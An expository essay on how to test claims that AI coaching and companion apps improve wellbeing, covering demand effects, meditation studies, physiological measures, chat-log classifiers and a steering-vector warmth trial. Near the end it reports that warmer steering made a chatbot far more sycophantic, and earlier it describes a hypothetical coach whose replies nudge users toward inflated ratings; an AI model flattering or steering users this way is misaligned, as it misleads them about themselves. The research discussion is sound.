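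Economists have mostly found smaller effects. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) describes seven online experiments in which about 19,000 people did one of eleven standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger. The researchers told some participants that they expected them to give, invest or work more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. After these mild hints, the two groups differed by only 0.13 standard deviations (SD) on average. With a stronger version, which said that participants would "do us a favor" by doing more or less, they differed by 0.6 SD.

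*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) tested whether telling people the hypothesis changes their responses, and found no evidence that it does. The 2,254 participants played a money-sharing game, judged a moral dilemma or took part in an exercise meant to change their attitude to a group. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the field in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that the likely impact of these effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, strong hints did not cancel or reverse real effects, but in larger online samples they sometimes produced an apparent effect where there was none.

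Much of this evidence concerns choices about money or effort. Rating yourself 65 for calmness instead of 60 takes no money or effort, and few people know their calmness to the nearest 5 points. Ratings of feelings may therefore be easier to influence than the choices the economists studied.

Demand biases a trial only if it differs between the groups. De Quidt and colleagues express the observed difference as the true effect, plus demand in the treatment group, minus demand in the control group. If app users add 3 points to their scores out of politeness and the control group adds 1, the trial overstates the effect by 2 points. If both groups add 3, the difference is unaffected. Random assignment doesn't make demand equal, because the app itself is one of the cues to what the researchers hope to find.

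### Why meditation studies are exposed

Researchers often deal with demand by hiding the treatment or the hypothesis. Abdoun, Zorn and colleagues (2019) explain in *Training novice practitioners to reliably report their meditation experience using shared phenomenological dimensions* that this is hard with meditation, because people who follow an instruction to watch the breath must know what the instruction is. A convincing sham, like the one in Noone and Hogan's trial, can hide which version people are getting, but they still know they are doing something meant to help.

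Questionnaires also share wording with the lessons, which adds to the problem. A student who remembers her teacher's advice to stay in the present without judging knows which answer is right, whether or not she has changed.

The teachers may have a stake in that answer. *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, a review of trials on kindness and related behaviour, found that researchers provided the training themselves in 48% of studies and that only one study controlled for participants' expectations. In *What can Neuroscience Learn from Contemplative Practices?*, Josipovic and Baars (2015) listed weak controls for placebo and demand among the problems meditation research has had since its early days.

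### Testing novices' reports against their reaction times

Abdoun and colleagues looked for evidence that demand effects do not fully explain what meditators report. They gave a weekend meditation course in Lyon to 42 people who had never meditated, then asked them to practise at home for 20 to 30 minutes a day and log their practice. The researchers promised that no one would be removed from the study for skipping practice, so participants had less reason to exaggerate how much they had done.

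Later, 25 of these novices and 25 experts meditated while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Each expert had more than 10,000 hours of practice. Participants alternated between focused attention (keeping the mind on one object) and open monitoring (noticing whatever comes up). During most of the session, they also reported whether they had seen faint patterns flash on a screen. After each block of about six minutes, they rated from 1 to 7 how stable and how clear their minds had been and how broad their attention had been.

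Novices reported broader attention during open monitoring than during focused attention. Abdoun and colleagues accept that this could be a demand effect, because novices could guess the expected answer from the names of the two practices.

The reaction times were a better test because participants would find it hard to fake a pattern that matched their ratings. Earlier research had found that people's reaction times vary more when their minds wander. When novices rated their minds as more stable, their reaction times did vary less, with an average correlation of about −0.25 (0 means no link and −1 a perfect inverse one).

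The researchers used clarity as a comparison because ratings of clarity and stability tend to rise and fall together. If novices had given high marks to any block that seemed to go well, both ratings should have correlated with reaction times about equally. The correlation was weaker for clarity, at about −0.14, than for stability, and the difference was barely statistically significant. Novices with more hours of practice distinguished the two qualities better, and practice predicted this ability better than scores on a questionnaire about presenting oneself favourably did.

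Another result counts against the explanation that participants were simply being polite. Novices did not rate their minds as significantly more stable or clearer during meditation than at rest, though participants eager to please presumably would have.

The study is good evidence that people's reports can follow real changes from one block to the next. But someone can rank her blocks accurately and still add a point to every rating, and a correlation within one person wouldn't reveal the inflation. The study also doesn't show that training made the reports more accurate, because nobody tested the novices before the course. The ratings were coarse, since 41 of the 50 participants used only three of the seven points for stability and clarity.

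### What people hear about an AI before they use it

In 2023, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Arizona State University tested how much a chatbot's description affects what people think of it. For *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, they randomly assigned 310 people to three groups. They told one group that a mental health chatbot cared about the user's well-being, another that it had no motives and the third that it was manipulative. Everyone then talked to the chatbot for about half an hour and decided whether they would recommend it to a friend.

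About half of the participants talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3. The chatbot was the same for all of them, but their average ratings differed significantly depending on how it had been described.

| Rating of the GPT-3 chatbot, 1 to 7 | Described as caring | Described as having no motives | Described as manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| Empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
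| Effective at giving mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |

The gap between "caring" and "no motives" in ratings of advice quality is about 0.44 SD, larger than many of the treatment effects in earlier sections. The other participants talked to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. They rated it very low on all three questions, and the description made no significant difference, apparently because the program kept repeating itself.

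The ratings could reflect expectancy or demand. Someone who rates a chatbot as empathetic just after reading that it cares may be giving her own impression or repeating the description. Zewe reports in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* that 88% of people told the chatbot was caring believed it, but fewer than half of those told it was manipulative did.

Zewe also reports that conversations grew more positive among people who thought the chatbot was caring and more negative among those who thought it was manipulative. If hopeful users write warmer messages and get warmer replies, their expectations change the treatment itself, which can't happen with a pill or a recording. But this analysis grouped people by what they had come to believe, and a bad conversation may have convinced some of them that the chatbot was manipulative. The experiment also measured opinions of the chatbot rather than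 mood, and current systems are far more capable than GPT-3.

High expectations do not always lead to high ratings, as von Felten, Müller and Schöning found in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026). They asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse, which they described differently in each of three rounds. In one round, they said it was just a mouse. In the other two, they falsely said that AI was helping, in one by correcting the students' movements and in the other by adjusting the mouse to signals from their bodies.

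Before each round, students rated how well they expected to do compared with the other rounds. They averaged 3.6 out of 7 for the plain mouse and 5.6 for each of the "AI" versions. Their speed, accuracy, and ratings of effort and ease of use then differed little between versions, and not by a statistically reliable amount. In interviews, though, many students said that the supposed AI had helped, and some called the mouse smoother or faster. Nobody suspected a trick. The "AI" label affected students' answers to the standard questionnaires less than their free comments, which is a reason to distrust testimonials.

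Ratings of calmness may not be equally resistant to expectation. The study had 28 participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect. People clicking on a target also see immediately how well they are doing, while a user judging whether the past week was calm can much more easily find what she expects.

### Evening out hope and hiding the aim

Researchers can ask people how much they expect to benefit over the four weeks and check whether the groups differ. The best time to ask is after one session with the invented app or one recorded breathing exercise, because before that people know only the description. If both groups expect the same benefit, expectation is unlikely to explain a later advantage for the app.

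People given a sham treatment may expect less benefit than people given the real one. *Feasibility and Acceptability of a Smartphone-Delivered Mindfulness Intervention for Stress Reduction*, a trial in Singapore, compared a mindfulness app with sham meditation. The mindfulness group rated their treatment's likely success at 6.69 out of 10, while the sham group rated theirs at 5.13, a gap of roughly 0.7 standard deviations. The researchers adjusted their main analysis for expectations.

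Adjusting for expectation can remove part of the real effect. A user who sleeps well after her first session, for example, will expect more from the app because it has already helped her. Asking users what they expect both before and after the first session helps show how much the session changed their expectations. *Pain, mindfulness, and placebo* describes a trial that did this with a mindfulness group, two kinds of sham and an audiobook. However, people may also give higher expectation ratings to be polite.

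Researchers can use neutral framing to try to give both groups the same hopes from the start. Under the *Protocol for a randomized controlled trial of mindfulness-based stress reduction* in older adults, researchers advertise "two mind–body interventions" for healthy ageing, without singling out mindfulness. The invented trial could recruit for a study of two evening routines. In a study that asks people to give up a technology, the control group can give it up for a single day, so that both groups abstain. But neutral recruitment can't remove the expectations people have formed from what they've already heard about AI, and the framing is no longer neutral once the app greets its user with a promise of calm.

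Researchers could go further and conceal the hypothesis, for example by saying that they are studying daily habits and placing the calmness question among others about meals and screen time. Participants may still guess the hypothesis and not say so. Corneille and Lush cite a study in which researchers told participants the hypothesis at the start, but none of them admitted to knowing it in interviews afterwards. Researchers also have an interest in believing that the concealment worked, because they would rather not discard data. In the Singapore trial, participants' average score for awareness of the hypothesis was close to the middle of the scale, which could mean that everyone was unsure or that half had guessed it.

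Another check is to ask outsiders how they would expect to feel. *In (visual) search for a new distraction*, a study of ways to handle unpleasant emotions, had a separate group imagine how they would feel with each technique. If these predictions differ from what actual users report, a wish to give the expected answer is a poor explanation for the reports. If they match, the check is inconclusive, because a treatment can work just as people expect.

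Researchers can also measure outcomes that the treatment should not affect. Users of the coaching app might rate both their calmness and their satisfaction with the local bus service. If both ratings rise by 5 points compared with the control group, the app has probably made people give higher ratings in general. This check has two weaknesses. A participant who wants to help will inflate her calmness rating but not her bus rating, and someone who really is in a better mood may rate the buses higher too.

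### Provoking the wish to please

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth take the opposite approach and encourage demand to see how far it can move the results. In the invented trial, the researchers would randomly split both the app group and the control group into three just before the final questionnaire. They would tell one third of each group, "We expect people who read this to rate themselves as calmer than they normally would." Another third would read the same sentence with "less calm" instead of "calmer", and the rest would get no hint. Suppose these are the average calmness scores.

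| Group | Hint towards less calm | No hint | Hint towards more calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | 57 | 60 | 63 |
| Control | 53 | 55 | 57 |

Without hints, the effect is 60 − 55 = 5 points. To find the lowest plausible effect, the researchers assume that app users inflated their scores and the control group understated theirs. They compare app users who got the negative hint with controls who got the positive one, which gives 57 − 57 = 0. Reversing the hints gives the highest plausible effect, 63 − 53 = 10. The effect without demand should lie between 0 and 10 points, so politeness could explain the whole result.

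Giving both groups the same hint produces a narrower range. The effect is 57 − 53 = 4 points with the negative hint and 63 − 57 = 6 with the positive one. This suggests that 5 is about right if we also assume that people in both groups respond to the researchers' wishes in much the same way.

The people in this example respond unusually strongly to hints. Calmness has an SD of 20 points in the invented trials, so the 6-point gap between app users who got opposite hints is 0.3 SD. That is slightly more than de Quidt and colleagues found with mild hints in any of their eleven tasks. If the gap in both groups were instead the average they found, 0.13 SD or 2.6 points, the bounds would be roughly 2.4 and 7.6, and demand could not explain all of the benefit. Both pairs of bounds also have the usual sampling uncertainty.

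The method assumes that people on average move in the direction of the hint, and that the hint is at least as strong as the cues they already had. A one-sentence hint may be weaker than the cues from four weeks with an app that talks about calm every night. If so, the true range is wider than the bounds. The "favor" wording would be safer, but it could make the range too wide to be useful.

The bounds can also fail if the hint changes the feeling itself, as de Quidt and colleagues acknowledge. This is a bigger problem for emotions than for sharing money. Someone who reads that she will feel calmer may become calmer, just as some people tasted salt in pure water. Giving the hint only at the end, and asking about the past week instead of the present moment, reduces this risk, but the hint may still affect what people remember. The method also divides participants into six groups, so the trial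 needs more people.

### When the chatbot asks for the rating

A coaching app can itself ask users to rate their feelings during a conversation. Suppose the coach ends a session by writing that it loved spending the evening with the user, then asks how calm she feels from 0 to 100. She may not want to disappoint it, even if she doubts that it has feelings. De Quidt and colleagues allow the wish to please to depend on who is asking, and a coach that has been warm to her for four weeks may influence her answer more than a stranger with a form would.

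The coach's replies can also teach users to give higher ratings. If a rating of 40 leads to ten more minutes of concerned questions and a rating of 80 leads to a cheerful goodnight, a tired user will soon learn to type 80. A coach that mentions yesterday's score before asking for a new one also encourages her to report a higher number. A control group without a chatbot isn't exposed to these influences, so comparing the two groups doesn't remove the bias.

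A chatbot could also get more honest answers than a person would, because some users may find it easier to admit to a machine that they feel terrible. The company can measure the difference by randomly assigning app users to give their final rating either to the coach or on a plain form from the researchers. If the averages are 63 with the coach and 60 on the form, the 3-point difference comes from how users were asked. The experiment can't show which average is closer to how people feel, but the form is the better choice for the trial because the control group can fill it in too.

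## Checking self-reports against behaviour, bodies and chat logs

A plain form keeps the coach's friendliness from influencing the ratings, but a user who wants the app to work can still give herself a higher score. Researchers can gather evidence that depends less on her answers by recording her heart rate, tracking her sleep, asking her sister how she seems or analysing what she types. These all measure calmness indirectly, and each can mislead differently.

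### Bodily signals

A wristband may not be able to check whether someone who reports feeling calm really does. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) combined 202 laboratory studies in which researchers provoked emotions such as anger, fear, disgust, sadness and happiness in adults and measured signals such as heart rate, breathing and sweat. The emotions did affect the body, but the pattern of responses did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Responses also varied a good deal between studies of the same emotion, and the method of provoking it, such as a film or an imagined scene, explained little of the variation.

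Siegel and colleagues favour a theory that predicts this result. On their view, the body prepares for whatever the person is about to do, so someone who shouts in anger and someone who freezes in anger will show different patterns. People who believe in distinct patterns can reply that laboratories rarely provoke intense emotion. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* lists this as one explanation for the variability. Even if intense emotions do have distinct patterns, that doesn't help much with a coaching app, because the feelings it works on are usually mild too.

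Bodily signals can still give coarser information. According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, a review of experiments on healthy adults, skin conductance (which rises with sweating) and pupil size mainly reflect how stirred up a person is. Heart rate and facial muscle activity are more closely tied to whether the feeling is pleasant. Skin conductance is therefore the best of these measures for checking a claim about calmness, but it also rises in a hot room.

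Random assignment balances the effect of hot rooms across the groups, but the app's exercises can also change the body directly. Five minutes of sitting still and breathing slowly will probably lower a user's heart rate even if she is as worried as before. A reading at the end of a session would mostly confirm that she did the exercise. Readings at random times on other days would be better evidence that she is calmer.

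### Grey matter

Brain scans often don't settle such questions, despite their reputation for doing so, and meditation research shows why. In 2011, Britta Hölzel and colleagues scanned 16 people before and after an eight-week course of mindfulness-based stress reduction, and 17 people on a waiting list. *Mindfulness Practice and Increases in Gray Matter Density, Gray Matter Volume*, a review of such studies, lists the areas where grey matter, the tissue that holds most of the brain's nerve cell bodies, had become denser in the meditators, including the left hippocampus, which is involved in memory and emotion. Popular articles then spread the idea that a few weeks of meditation can measurably change the brain.

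In *Non-replication of structural brain changes from Mindfulness-Based Stress Reduction* (2021, published in *Science Advances* in 2022), Kral, Davis and colleagues tried to repeat the finding with 218 people who had never meditated. They randomly assigned 75 to the mindfulness course, 73 to the Health Enhancement Program (the matched course without meditation) and 70 to a waiting list. They found no difference between the groups in the volume, density or thickness of grey matter, either across the whole brain or in the areas that earlier studies had identified.

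In one result that pointed the other way, people on the mindfulness course who practised more at home had a larger reduction in the right amygdala, an area involved in fear. But the result did not hold up when Kral and colleagues analysed the data in other ways. People also choose how much to practise, so practice may not have caused the difference. The University of Wisconsin–Madison, where the team works, suggests that self-selection may also have skewed the earlier research.

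*Mindfulness related changes in grey matter* (Pernet, Belov and colleagues, 2021), a review published shortly before, concluded that meditation does change grey matter. It estimated a difference of about 1 standard deviation between meditators and other people. Most of its 25 studies compared existing meditators with non-meditators at a single time, so the differences may have been there before anyone meditated. The estimate also used the largest difference that each study reported anywhere in the brain. A scan covers thousands of places, so the largest difference will look large even if meditation has no effect. Pernet and colleagues acknowledge this bias and note that the more precise studies found weaker effects.

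Their review excluded courses that include yoga, such as mindfulness-based stress reduction, so it doesn't directly contradict Kral's result. Longer training may also have effects that eight weeks of training doesn't. Kral and colleagues cite a trial of 12-week courses in which some areas of the cortex became thicker.

Meditators' reports of feeling better can be accurate even when scans find no brain changes. In *Hippocampal circuits underlie improvements in self‐reported anxiety following mindfulness training*, average stress scores fell by 4.6 points after a mindfulness course and 3.7 after a course of stress-management education, with no significant difference between the two. The left hippocampus shrank by about 0.7% in both groups. Extra grey matter wouldn't show that people felt less stressed, so a company testing a four-week coaching app has better uses for its money than brain scans.

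### Counting breaths

A behavioural test can ask people to demonstrate an ability instead of claiming it. In *A mind you can count on*, Levinson, Stoll and colleagues (2014) developed such a test for mindfulness, which they defined as awareness of the present moment. Participants repeatedly count their breaths from 1 to 9, pressing one key for breaths 1 to 8 and another for breath 9. Someone whose mind wanders will tend to press the second key too early or too late.

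In the first of their studies, 120 people got 22% of their counts wrong on average. About every 90 seconds, a computer prompt had them report where their attention was. They reported less mind-wandering when their count was right. In another study, long-term meditators counted more accurately than novices of the same age. Both results suggest that the task measures roughly what its designers intended.

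But people who counted well scored only slightly higher on two mindfulness questionnaires, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.21. *Towards an Objective Measure of Mindfulness* (Wong, Massar and colleagues, 2018) also found a weak link among 127 students.

Participants who want to please the researchers can still score better on a task that is hard to fake, because they will try harder. Levinson and colleagues cite evidence that paying people improved some attention scores as much as mindfulness training did. MacCoon, MacLean and colleagues found that a mindfulness course improved sustained attention no more than an active control did (*No Sustained Attention Differences in a Longitudinal Randomized Trial*, 2014).

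The breath-counting task can also overlap with the training. In *Measuring mindfulness in children*, Zhuang, Michaelson and colleagues (2025) gave the task to children aged 9 to 13, and 67 of them then did short audio exercises at home for one or two weeks. Their breath counting improved, but their scores on a mindfulness questionnaire did not. The researchers suggest that the task may be more sensitive to training than the questionnaire. That is possible, but some of the exercises involved counting breaths, all the children had already tried the task once, and there was no control group.

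### What a weak correlation can mean

When a questionnaire and a task barely agree, it is tempting to trust the task because it looks more objective. The correlation alone can't justify that. Both measures contain random error, which weakens the link between them even if they measure the same thing:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

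Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and describes how consistently a measure ranks the same people. Levinson and colleagues found a reliability of 0.60 for breath counting over one week. If the questionnaire's reliability is 0.80, the two measures would correlate at only √(0.60 × 0.80) = 0.69 even if both measured exactly the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.20 then implies a true correlation of 0.20 ÷ 0.69 = 0.29, so random error explains only part of the disagreement.

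The rest has several possible explanations. Breath counting tests attention during one quiet session, while the questionnaires cover ordinary life, and someone can be attentive in one setting but not the other. The questionnaires may also partly measure how people like to see themselves. In Zhuang's study, children who scored higher on a scale of favourable self-presentation also scored higher on all three mindfulness questionnaires, but not on breath counting. This is a reason to doubt the questionnaires, but it doesn't validate breath counting, since a test of finger coordination might also be unrelated to favourable self-presentation.

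To find out which measure is wrong, researchers need independent evidence, such as whether either measure predicts who makes fewer careless mistakes at work. They should also separate differences between people from the effect of a treatment. If the invented app gave every user 5 extra points of calmness and 15 extra minutes of sleep, the correlation between calmness and sleep among users would not change. A weak correlation between two measures therefore doesn't rule out a benefit on both.

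### Sleep, company and people who know the user

In AI trials, everyday behaviour is a more useful measure than a laboratory task. Comments in the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, a survey of Character.AI users, suggest what to look for. One user had stayed up until two in the morning role-playing with a character, and another no longer talked to their husband. Researchers can also record whether people choose to say goodbye to the chatbot when given the option, as a sign of attachment.

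A wristband can estimate sleep from movement, so researchers don't have to rely on a user's memory of the night. But it may count lying still as sleep. If the invented app leads a breathing exercise in bed, the wristband could record ten minutes of sleep while the user is awake and listening. The researchers could reduce this error by having everyone do their evening activity in a chair.

Time with other people is harder to record. Phone logs show calls and messages but miss dinner with a friend, and a record of an hour together doesn't show whether it was spent arguing. A short evening diary covers more. It is still a self-report, but "Whom did you talk to today?" leaves less room for interpretation than "How connected do you feel?" Phang, Lampe and colleagues' *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) also used self-reports to measure socialising, through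 a questionnaire about contact with family and friends.

A friend or partner can report things that a user doesn't notice, such as snapping at the children or checking a phone during meals. In 2010, the psychologist Simine Vazire checked people's ratings of themselves and their friends' ratings of them against laboratory tests. People were better judges of their own anxiety, while friends were better judges of qualities such as intelligence. So a friend's or partner's report is a poor substitute for the user's own rating of calmness, but a good source on whether the user has become easier to live with.

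Reports from people close to the user aren't fully independent either. If the user tells her sister that the app has changed her life, the sister may repeat it to the researchers. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about specific events in the past week, asking people close to the control group the same questions, and not telling anyone they interview which group their friend or relative is in. If the app has replaced the user's evening calls with her sister, the sister's report is also evidence of how the app affects the sister herself.

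### The Facebook experiment

Text is an attractive measure because people produce so much of it without filling in a form. In a study published in 2014, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic colleagues changed what 689,003 Facebook users saw in their news feeds for one week in January 2012. They hid some of the friends' posts that contained positive words from one group and some that contained negative words from another, while control groups lost posts at random. Software then compared the users' own posts with lists of positive and negative words.

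People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote, and people who saw fewer negative posts used slightly fewer negative words. The largest effects were about 0.02 SD, which would be 0.4 points out of 100 on the invented app's calmness scale. The researchers could detect such a small difference because their sample was very large, and they argued that small effects matter across so many users.

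The experiment is good evidence that the feed influenced what people wrote, but weak evidence about how they felt. A program that counts words can score "I am not happy" as positive. Users might also have written less cheerfully because joking seemed out of place among gloomy posts, and people who posted nothing supplied no data.

The experiment also caused a dispute over consent. Kramer and colleagues treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, though users didn't know about the experiment and couldn't opt out. The journal later published an expression of concern about this, which also noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US rules on research with human subjects. Defenders replied that companies alter feeds all the time and that this one had at least published its results. Phang and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI or the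 Massachusetts Institute of Technology, take the stricter view that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and choose to join it. They observed ordinary ChatGPT users without experimenting on them, and recruited consenting volunteers for a separate trial.

### How OpenAI looked for emotion in ChatGPT conversations

For the observational part, Phang and colleagues used a language model instead of a word list. They wrote 25 questions, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name or whether the user was seeking company out of loneliness. The model started with five broad questions and moved on to the detailed ones only if the answer to a related broad question was yes. No person read the conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes an analysis of nearly 40 million interactions.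 The full paper reports about 36 million classifications of just over 3 million conversations, so the larger number seems to reflect how many questions the model answered.

Most conversations contained no sign of emotional engagement. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most users rarely or never triggered a given question, while a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide this small group. These findings cover only emotion that showed in the words of English-language conversations, so someone who asks for a soup recipe because she is lonely would not count.

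Comparing voice and text shows why researchers can't establish causes from logs. In ordinary use, most of the emotional signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. When the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice led to more of these signs. In ordinary use, people who want an emotional conversation may choose to speak.

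The trial also showed that a chatbot's emotional language is a poor guide to the user's. A voice with a more engaging personality expressed more emotion than a neutral one, but its users did not clearly express more. A score that covers both sides of the conversation could therefore rise because the company made its coach more effusive.

### Validating a model that scores feelings

Mitchell and colleagues warn that, without proper validation, scores a model infers from text are only weak approximations that may not carry over to other settings. Developers first have to decide whether the score describes the words, the writer's feeling at that moment or a lasting condition such as depression. They can check a score for the words by comparing the model with several trained readers. If the score describes the writer's feeling, they need the writers' own ratings from the same moment, because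 readers and the model may misread a joke in the same way.

Overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose that writers were distressed in 50 of 1,000 conversations, and a model flags 40 of those but also 95 of the other 950. Its accuracy is 89.5%, but only 40 of its 135 flags, about 30%, are correct. A model that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate and miss all 50 cases of distress. Developers should report both the share of distressed people the model flags and the share of its flags that are correct, tested on people whose data they did not use to build the model.

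Flagging a whole conversation because of one flagged message makes false flags more likely in longer conversations, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. If each message has a 1% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, a 5-message chat has about a 5% chance of a false flag and a 50-message chat about 39%. Heavy users could look more emotional just because they write more.

Phang and colleagues checked their questions against a small set of internal examples. They also compared the results with survey answers from about 400 users. Users who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered many of the questions more often. This difference supports using the scores to compare groups, but it doesn't show that the model can recognise one user's loneliness at a particular time.

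Role-play makes the task harder. In the Character.AI study, a model summarised donated chats and sorted them by topic. One example under emotional support describes a user who wants the strength to carry on a legacy and play a role "in an ongoing conflict", which sounds more like a fantasy plot than a personal problem. The researchers tested the topics by asking people to spot the summary that didn't belong in a group, and people succeeded at least 93% of the time. This shows that the topics were coherent, but it doesn't show that the model could distinguish a user's own troubles from those of the character she was playing.

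The invented app could also mislead a model by teaching users to write "energy" instead of "nerves". The control group has no chats to compare, so the researchers could ask everyone to write a paragraph about their week on the same form. They should then compare the model's ratings with people's own and check whether the errors are similar in both groups.

### Who donates their chats

Independent researchers usually have to ask users for their logs. In the Character.AI study, 237 people donated theirs. Donors were more likely to be single, had used the service for longer and were more comfortable confiding in chatbots, while people with higher well-being were less likely to donate. According to the supplement's text, donors used the service more intensely than other participants, but according to its table they used it less intensely, once the other differences are taken into account. Donors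 could also remove sensitive passages, so the logs may lack the conversations that matter most.

The researchers tried to correct for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and uses it to adjust the later analysis. The method works best when the estimate includes something that affects whether people donate but not the outcome. Theirs used age, gender, relationship status and time on the service, but being single could easily affect loneliness directly. The correction is better than none, but the donors' chats may still not represent everyone's.

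A company can analyse chat logs without asking users to donate them, but it still needs volunteers to check the results. OpenAI offered its survey only on the web, although the voice mode it was studying had started on phones. In a trial, researchers can ask everyone to agree to logging before they join. This avoids losing participants who refuse logging halfway through, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that people may talk differently if they know researchers will analyse their conversations.

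### A rule for combining the measures

Before the trial, the app's makers should write down which way each measure ought to move if the claim is true, and what else could move it. Two measures that agree strengthen the case only if the same error couldn't have produced both results. If they conflict, the researchers should check whether both are precise enough to show a real difference, then whether they cover the same thing over the same period, and only then ask which is wrong. People's own ratings should carry the most weight in judging how calm they feel, unless there is specific evidence of bias, such as a change in how they rate the people in the vignettes.

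Suppose app users rate themselves 5 points calmer than the control group, and that this difference is statistically reliable.

| What else the trial finds | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Users sleep longer, and partners who don't know the groups report fewer outbursts | Strong support, because politeness on a form can't easily explain all three results |
| Users' messages to the coach sound calmer, but nothing else changes | Little extra support, because the coach may have taught them what to write |
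| Heart rate is lower just after sessions but not at other times | Support for relief during the exercise, not for a calmer week |
| Sleep differs by 5 minutes, with a 95% interval from −15 to 25 | No real conflict, because the sleep measure is too imprecise |
| Users spend 40 fewer minutes a week with friends | A possible cost, which does not make the calmness rating wrong |

The company should report the lost time with friends separately from the calmness score, and ask the users and their friends whether they miss that time.

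## Testing repeated use over weeks

A trial that stops after one session can't detect how a user's response to the invented coaching app changes over weeks. The app may be most interesting on the first evening. By the third week, the user knows how the coach will greet her and which exercise it will suggest when she mentions her landlord. She may also have grown fond of it, or come to rely on having something to talk to at 9 p.m.

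### What one session can't show

People pay more attention to a new system and may enjoy the surprise of it, which researchers call a novelty effect. Their response also weakens with repetition, which is called habituation, so the tenth evening of praise improves their mood less than the first. Both effects make a system that appeals to people immediately look better in a one-session trial than it would over weeks of use.

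One session can also make a good system look bad. Breathing exercises feel awkward at first, and a plain-spoken coach may seem cold until its advice starts to work. Suppose users of the invented app rate a chatty version 70 out of 100 for enjoyment on the first evening and a plain version 60, but the chatty version loses half a point each evening while the plain one gains a quarter of a point. The 10-point lead shrinks by 0.75 points an evening and is gone after about 13 evenings. A company that tested each version for only one evening would choose the chatty one, which people enjoy less in the second half of the month.

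Attachment takes even longer to form. Few people would miss a coach they had talked to for ten minutes, so researchers can learn almost nothing from a single session about how people would feel if they lost it.

### Liking and wanting

In addiction research, "liking" is the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and "wanting" is the motivation to seek or continue it. The two usually go together. In the 1990s, the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge argued that after repeated drug use, the sight of a pipe or a familiar street corner can trigger a stronger and stronger urge, even though the drug gives no more pleasure than before. A milder example is someone who picks up her phone dozens of times a day but enjoys very little of what she finds there.

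Kirk and colleagues applied this distinction to chatbots. They measured liking by asking people after every conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. They measured wanting mainly through a weekly question about separation distress, in which people rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were finished. This question only loosely matches Robinson and Berridge's concept of wanting, which can drive behaviour that a person does not consciously desire. People can also be sad at the end of a holiday without craving another one.

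Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in good human relationships while healthy attachment deepens, so falling enjoyment and growing attachment are not always a bad sign. They think the pattern becomes worrying when the attachment brings no benefit. A trial therefore has to measure benefits as well as liking and wanting.

### Setting the dose of warmth

Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to vary how warm a chatbot was. A language model converts text into lists of numbers, which a series of layers recalculates before the model produces its next word. The steering vector is an extra list of numbers, which the researchers trained on nearly 16,000 pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship with the user and the other avoiding it. Adding the vector at one layer made warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made cold ones more likely.

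The dose is the number the vector is multiplied by before it is added to the model's own numbers. If one of the model's numbers is 3.0 and the matching number in the vector is 0.4, a full dose (+1) changes 3.0 to 3.4, a half dose (+0.5) changes it to 3.2, and a full negative dose (−1) changes it to 2.6. At a dose of 0, the model behaves as its developer released it. In the trials, the warmest version joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences, while the coldest was formal and impersonal.

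The researchers steered the models instead of giving them instructions such as "be friendly" because users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different manner halfway through, instructed models shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point warmth scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25. In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with the steering dose, and the replies remained about as coherent.

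However, the vector also made the chatbot more sycophantic. In the researchers' tests, sycophancy rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than they used in the trials. People who preferred the warmer chatbot may therefore have preferred it because it agreed with them more.

### Four weeks of conversation

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot was a version of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta that is much less capable than current systems. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses of warmth (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), with about 400 people at each. They also randomly assigned people to emotional or political conversations, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier sessions. The emotional conversations were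 about health, careers and relationships. In the political conversations, the chatbot argued for a UK policy. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the last day, and dropout did not differ between the groups.

A second trial used the same conditions with 1,506 other people, who had one session and, about a month later, answered more questions. The two trials included 3,534 people.

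The table compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones in the four-week trial. All scales run from 0 to 100, and brackets give 95% intervals where the paper reports them.

| Rating | Warm minus cold, over the month | What changed with time |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 (5.4 to 9.5) | The advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (−1.9 to 2.3) | The difference stayed about the same |
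| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 points a week overall, and faster with warmer chatbots |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 points a week overall, and faster with warmer chatbots |
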